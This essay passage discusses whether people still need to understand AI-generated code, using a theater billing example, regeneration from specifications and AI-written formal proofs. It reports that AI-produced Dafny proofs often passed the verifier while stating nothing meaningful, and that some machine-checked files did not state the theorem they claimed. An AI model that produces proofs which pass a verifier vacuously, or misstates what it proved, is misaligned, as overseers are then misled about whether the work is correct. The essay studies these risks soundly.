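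But a compiler must preserve the meaning that the programming language gives each statement. Two correct compilers can produce different instructions, but the program must print the same ticket price. (C leaves some cases undefined, which are a well-known source of bugs.) English is much less precise. "Give children half price" doesn't specify who counts as a child, whether a child in a school group gets two discounts, or how to round half of $9.25. Two agents may both follow the instruction but make different choices, and the developer can find out what they chose only by reading the code, testing it or asking.

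Compilers have many bugs too, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. But a compiler's task is exactly defined, so researchers could prove that one, the realistic C compiler CompCert, does it correctly. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert as one of the first major successes of its kind. Nobody could prove the same about an agent that works from an ordinary English prompt, because the prompt has no exact meaning to check the code against.

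Defenders of the analogy can reply that people also leave choices open for human programmers. The theater's manager asked Ana for a children's discount and never read her code. An agent can even list the choices it made, so that the manager can overrule some of them. That is fair, but the manager could safely ignore the code because Ana understood it and would answer questions later. An agent can take her place only if its answers are good enough.

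### Asking the AI when you need to know

An agent can explain an unfamiliar module in a minute whenever anyone asks, so a team might have no more reason to remember its code than most people have to remember phone numbers.

The explanation may be wrong or invented, and readers may not retain even a correct one. The design engineer Geoffrey Litt (2026), in *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, warns that people easily believe they have understood something they have only read. Litt has agents write an explanation of each change that starts with background on the existing code, then gives the main idea, then goes through the new code in a sensible order. It ends with a five-question quiz, which Litt passes before sending the code to colleagues.

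Litt also uses AI to make learning more active. Claude wrote a script to move Litt's website to a framework Litt didn't know, and Litt could say little more than that the script looked about right. Litt then had Claude build a control panel to carry out the move step by step, with the old and new sites side by side. Litt reports learning about as much as from doing the work by hand, in much less time. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that AI could make understanding easier rather than unnecessary.

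Forgetting how code works can do harm even if developers can ask the AI again, because people ask only about things they suspect might matter. If nobody suspects that the refund rules affect the school invoices, nobody will ask about it before changing the rules. Wrong explanations are a less basic problem, and they should become rarer as models improve. A developer can also check an explanation of what the code does by running it, but that can't confirm an explanation of why somebody wrote it that way.

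### Waiting for a better model

Comprehension debt normally becomes harder to reduce as people forget the code or leave the team. Improvements in AI can make it easier, because next year's model may explain the same module faster and more reliably, or repair it without human help. A team might therefore benefit from waiting to learn how the code works.

Suppose it would take Ben 20 hours to learn the refund module today and only 10 hours next year, with better AI. There is a 30% chance that anyone will ever need the knowledge. If the team waits, it spends an average of 3 hours on learning. But when the need arises, it may arise suddenly, and the delay then causes damage worth H hours of work. Waiting is the better choice as long as

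3 + 0.3 × H < 20,

which means that H has to be below about 57 hours. Most teams could accept that for a module that prints posters. For the one that takes payments on opening night, the damage could be far greater. These figures are invented, and they also leave out forgetting, which makes waiting more attractive because Ben may remember little of the module by the time he needs it.

Even a better model won't have access to the reasons for a decision if nobody recorded them. Storey argues that reducing the debt means restoring knowledge of the intent, the constraints and the reasons for decisions, which is spread across people, documents, tests and conversations as well as code. If refunds stop 48 hours before a performance because of something the theater's bank said on the phone, a future model won't find that reason in the refund module. The team could reasonably postpone studying the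 code and still write down the reasons now. Storey reports that some developers use AI to reduce the work this upkeep takes.

Relying on better models also means assuming they will be able to work with the code today's agents write. SlopCodeBench found no clear sign that newer models write better-structured code, but they may be better at working with badly structured code, which would make structure matter less.

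### Writing the code again from a specification

If code takes little effort to produce, a team could also stop repairing it. It would keep a specification and tests, and have AI regenerate the program whenever it has to change. Naur recommended starting afresh once a program was dead, and Monperrus has shown an agent rebuilding itself from a short specification. People would then need to understand only the specification, which is much shorter than the code.

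Osmani objects in *Comprehension Debt* that no specification settles everything. Whoever implements it has to decide how to handle errors, unusual cases and performance trade-offs. Two engineers who correctly implement the same specification will build programs that behave differently in many visible ways, and users will care about some of those differences. A specification that ruled them all out would be more or less the program itself, and writing it could take more time than AI saves. Often nobody can write a correct specification in advance, because people find out what they want by using the program.

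Programmers call a related problem Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, regardless of what the developers promised in the documentation.

### Ten cents on an invoice

Suppose the theater bills schools once a month for their tickets. The specification says that schools get 15% off and that invoices are in dollars and cents. A ticket normally costs $9.25, so the discounted price is $7.8625, which the billing module has to round. The old module rounds the price of each ticket and then adds up the rounded prices. An agent regenerates the module, and the new version adds up the exact prices and then rounds the total.

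| Invoice for 40 school tickets | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Old module | 40 × $7.86 | $314.40 |
| New module | 40 × $7.8625 | $314.50 |

Both versions follow the specification. They also pass all the tests, because the tests use a ticket price of $10, which gives exactly $8.50 after the discount. But the largest school district's accounting software multiplies the printed ticket price by the number of tickets and rejects any invoice that doesn't match to the cent. Cara, who has since left, had learned this in a phone call and written the old rule to suit the software. Under the new rule, the district's payments stop.

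Supporters of regeneration have a good answer to this. Before switching, the team could run both modules on 12,000 old invoices and look at every difference. The rounding rule would show up at once, although nobody remembers it. A team could go further and require the new code to match the old code on every possible input. The startup Theorem's *lf-lean* does something like this for translations between two languages used for proofs. Its tool uses the existing code to produce a statement that any correct translation must satisfy, so nobody has to write a specification by hand.

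But the old module's behavior includes its mistakes. Say 2,300 of the invoices differ, 2,260 by a few cents and 40 by much more, because the old module never charged for tickets that schools added late. Demanding identical results would keep the undercharging along with the rounding rule, while accepting all the new results would lose the district's payments. Somebody has to know, or find out, that the cents matter to a customer and that the missing tickets are a mistake. An agent with access to the theater's email might work this out if somebody had put Cara's phone call in writing, or it could ask the district, if the district still remembered the call. People would then have little to do except approve the answer.

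The comparison is also hardest to use when the team regenerates the module to change what it does. If the discount rises to 20%, every school invoice will change, and the team has to find any unintended differences among the intended ones.

### Proofs instead of reading

Tests check a program on some inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) would much rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would choose AI-generated code with such a proof over handwritten code "any day". It doesn't matter if the model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

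Formally verifying software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Because the proofs concern the compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues had AI agents at Google DeepMind prove security properties of code for the messaging service Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that people have to trust.

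Those trusted lines matter because a proof covers only the property it states. Claude showed that 239 programs used for testing the libraries exit normally, without crashes, memory errors or failed assertions. The result holds for inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of one kind of processor. It doesn't rule out other bugs, so a billing module with the same guarantee could still charge every school twice. The Signal proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messages, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified".

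Choosing which property to prove takes knowledge of the system's surroundings. For the school invoices, an obvious one is that the total must be within half a cent of the exact discounted price. The new module satisfies this, but the old one is ten cents off. A team without Cara's knowledge would therefore have a valid proof in favor of the new module, even though it stops the payments.

A verifier can also accept code when little has been proved about it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve programming exercises in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using another team's published method. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but 94.7% of the accepted ones contained no statement of what the result should be. Only 1.9% tied the proof to a property defined in a separate specification. The method came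 with no guarantee of such a link, and a proof can be useful without one.

In the researchers' own system, every proof had to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. A specification that is too weak could cause this. Vempaty and colleagues describe a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the answer not be negative. The program returns 0 when given 5, 3 and 7, and its proof is still valid.

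People who use AI for proofs report that their own work has moved to the specification. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human labor went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. Category Labs, a blockchain company, describes in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* how it first proved a property of a simplified model of its balance checks and only later proved that the real code matched the model. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also see specification and modeling as the new bottleneck, though their employer sells this kind of work.

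Kleppmann agrees that the difficulty moves to the specification, but expects writing one to be far easier than writing the proof. Succinct's experience supports this. The company found that checking the definitions for a full cryptographic protocol, which can run to a thousand lines, was still much easier than verifying every argument in the underlying paper by hand. AI may also automate much of the specification work, just as textile makers automated one bottleneck after another. The programmer Armin Ronacher compares AI coding to the British textile industry, where faster weaving made yarn scarce and faster spinning then made fiber scarce, though he uses the comparison to argue that developers now struggle to keep up with their own pace.

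An objection to formal verification from the 1970s still partly holds. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people have read its proof, used it and tried to break it, and that nobody would do this for a long, dull proof about a program. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits their argument now that agents "leave a hole in our understanding" of the programs they write. Proof checkers have largely removed the need to read the steps, but people still have to examine the definitions. Keles notes that CompCert and other famous verified systems still had bugs, even though researchers reviewed them closely and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of verified software by perhaps a thousand, so most of it will never get that much attention.

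Some software also can't be formally verified yet. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that COBOL, an old language that many banks still use, lacks the tools needed for proofs, and that the tools for programs that run several processes at once are inadequate. Keles adds that user-facing parts, such as the layout of a booking page, have no exact standard of correctness to prove them against.

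### Having ideas about a system

All these arguments treat understanding as a way of checking the AI's work. Litt thinks this is the wrong reason to care about it, because agents are getting better at checking their own work. Instead, he argues that people need to understand a program to take part in designing it. A project takes many rounds of work with an agent, and a person who lacks the concepts will have fewer ideas for the next round. Willison (2026), who heard the talk, agrees and adds that people need to understand the code deeply enough to keep working on it with the model.

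Suppose Ana knows that the ticket program stores every seat in a school booking separately. She may realize that a school could return three tickets without canceling the whole trip. The manager, who thinks of a booking as a single unit, might never suggest allowing this.

Litt offers no measurements and works at Notion, which sells a workspace for the kind of shared explanations Litt recommends. The closest thing to a test is the study by Lim and colleagues, in which an agent did better after a person told it to change approach. That person had to follow the experiment's progress but may not have needed to read the code.

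Good ideas also come from people who have never seen the code. The manager knows which schools complain and why, and may contribute more than Ana. An agent with information about the separate seats could also suggest partial returns. Litt's argument is therefore a stronger reason to know what the program's parts are and what they make possible than to know how each function works.

### Which kind of understanding, for which program

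Much of the disagreement comes from treating four kinds of understanding as one. Someone can know the billing module's purpose (charging schools for their tickets), its interfaces (what it receives and sends, and who relies on that, including the district's software), its design reasons (such as why it rounds each ticket), or the individual lines that do the rounding. Cara's colleagues lost the district's payments because they didn't know one fact about an interface and the reason for one rule. They could have read every line of the old module without learning either.

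AI is most likely to replace human knowledge of individual lines of code, because the code is all in the repository, where an agent can read it, test it and sometimes prove things about it. AI has more trouble with purposes and reasons that exist only in people's heads. No study has measured how much of each kind of knowledge a team needs, so the table is a judgment based on the arguments above.

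| Software | Purpose | Interfaces | Design reasons | Individual lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | Needed | Which files it reads and changes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Business system | Needed | Needed, including habits of customers that nobody wrote down | Needed for rules about money, access and personal data | Needed only where mistakes are expensive and hard to notice |
| Safety-critical software | Needed | Needed, including equipment and operators | Needed throughout | Needed, except where a proof covers the right property |
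| Research code behind a scientific claim | The exact question it answers | Where the data come from | Needed for every choice that could change the result | Needed where the code selects data or calculates the result |

At least one person on the team, or someone the team can reach, should have the knowledge marked as needed, but not everyone has to. A script stops being a throwaway once somebody bases a decision on its output.

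When a proof replaces reading the code in safety-critical software, somebody still has to understand the stated property and the definitions behind it. A proof that the software for a radiation machine never crashes doesn't show that the machine gives the right dose. Somebody also has to answer for the dose if a patient is hurt. Osmani expects that "the AI wrote it and we didn't fully review it" will not be an acceptable explanation after a serious failure.

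Unlike other scientific claims, a mathematical theorem can be established without anyone understanding its proof. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long, and no human had read it by the end of November (Novaknown, *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read*, 2026). The hypothesis is still proved, because proof-checking software confirmed the steps and people can compare the short final statement with the one mathematicians have used for generations. That comparison is necessary, since Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its AI-written papers didn't state the theorem their paper claimed. Anyone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true still has to extract an explanation from the proof. An experiment has no such final statement to check, so a person who can't explain how the code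 chose and processed the data doesn't know what the result means.

### What would settle the question

Many of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could collect. In the projects that Rahman and colleagues followed, people still made most of the later commits to agent-written code. If the human share fell close to zero over several years, and failures and customer complaints didn't increase, understanding the code would clearly have lost much of its value. The case for waiting would also be stronger if new models could take over and extend programs that agents wrote in 2025 and nobody understood, without help from the original developers.

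Regeneration would look safe if teams replaced modules in running systems, compared the old and new behavior automatically, and customers rarely reported problems afterward. It would look much less safe if problems like the one with the district's rounding rule kept getting through, especially if a former developer could have predicted them. For proofs, researchers could collect the bugs that users find in verified software and count how many involve a property the proof didn't cover. People would have less need to know the system if agents could find those missing properties without help. But if people who knew the system found most of them, Kleppmann's preference for proofs over review would need a condition.

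Litt's claim that participation is the better reason to understand code needs a different test. Researchers could give many teams the same agents and randomly assign half of them to pass a quiz on each change before merging it. After a year, they could compare how quickly the teams recovered from unfamiliar failures and how well users liked the features the teams came up with. If the quizzed teams recovered no faster but had better ideas, Litt would be right. If they did no better at either, the quizzes would have wasted their time.
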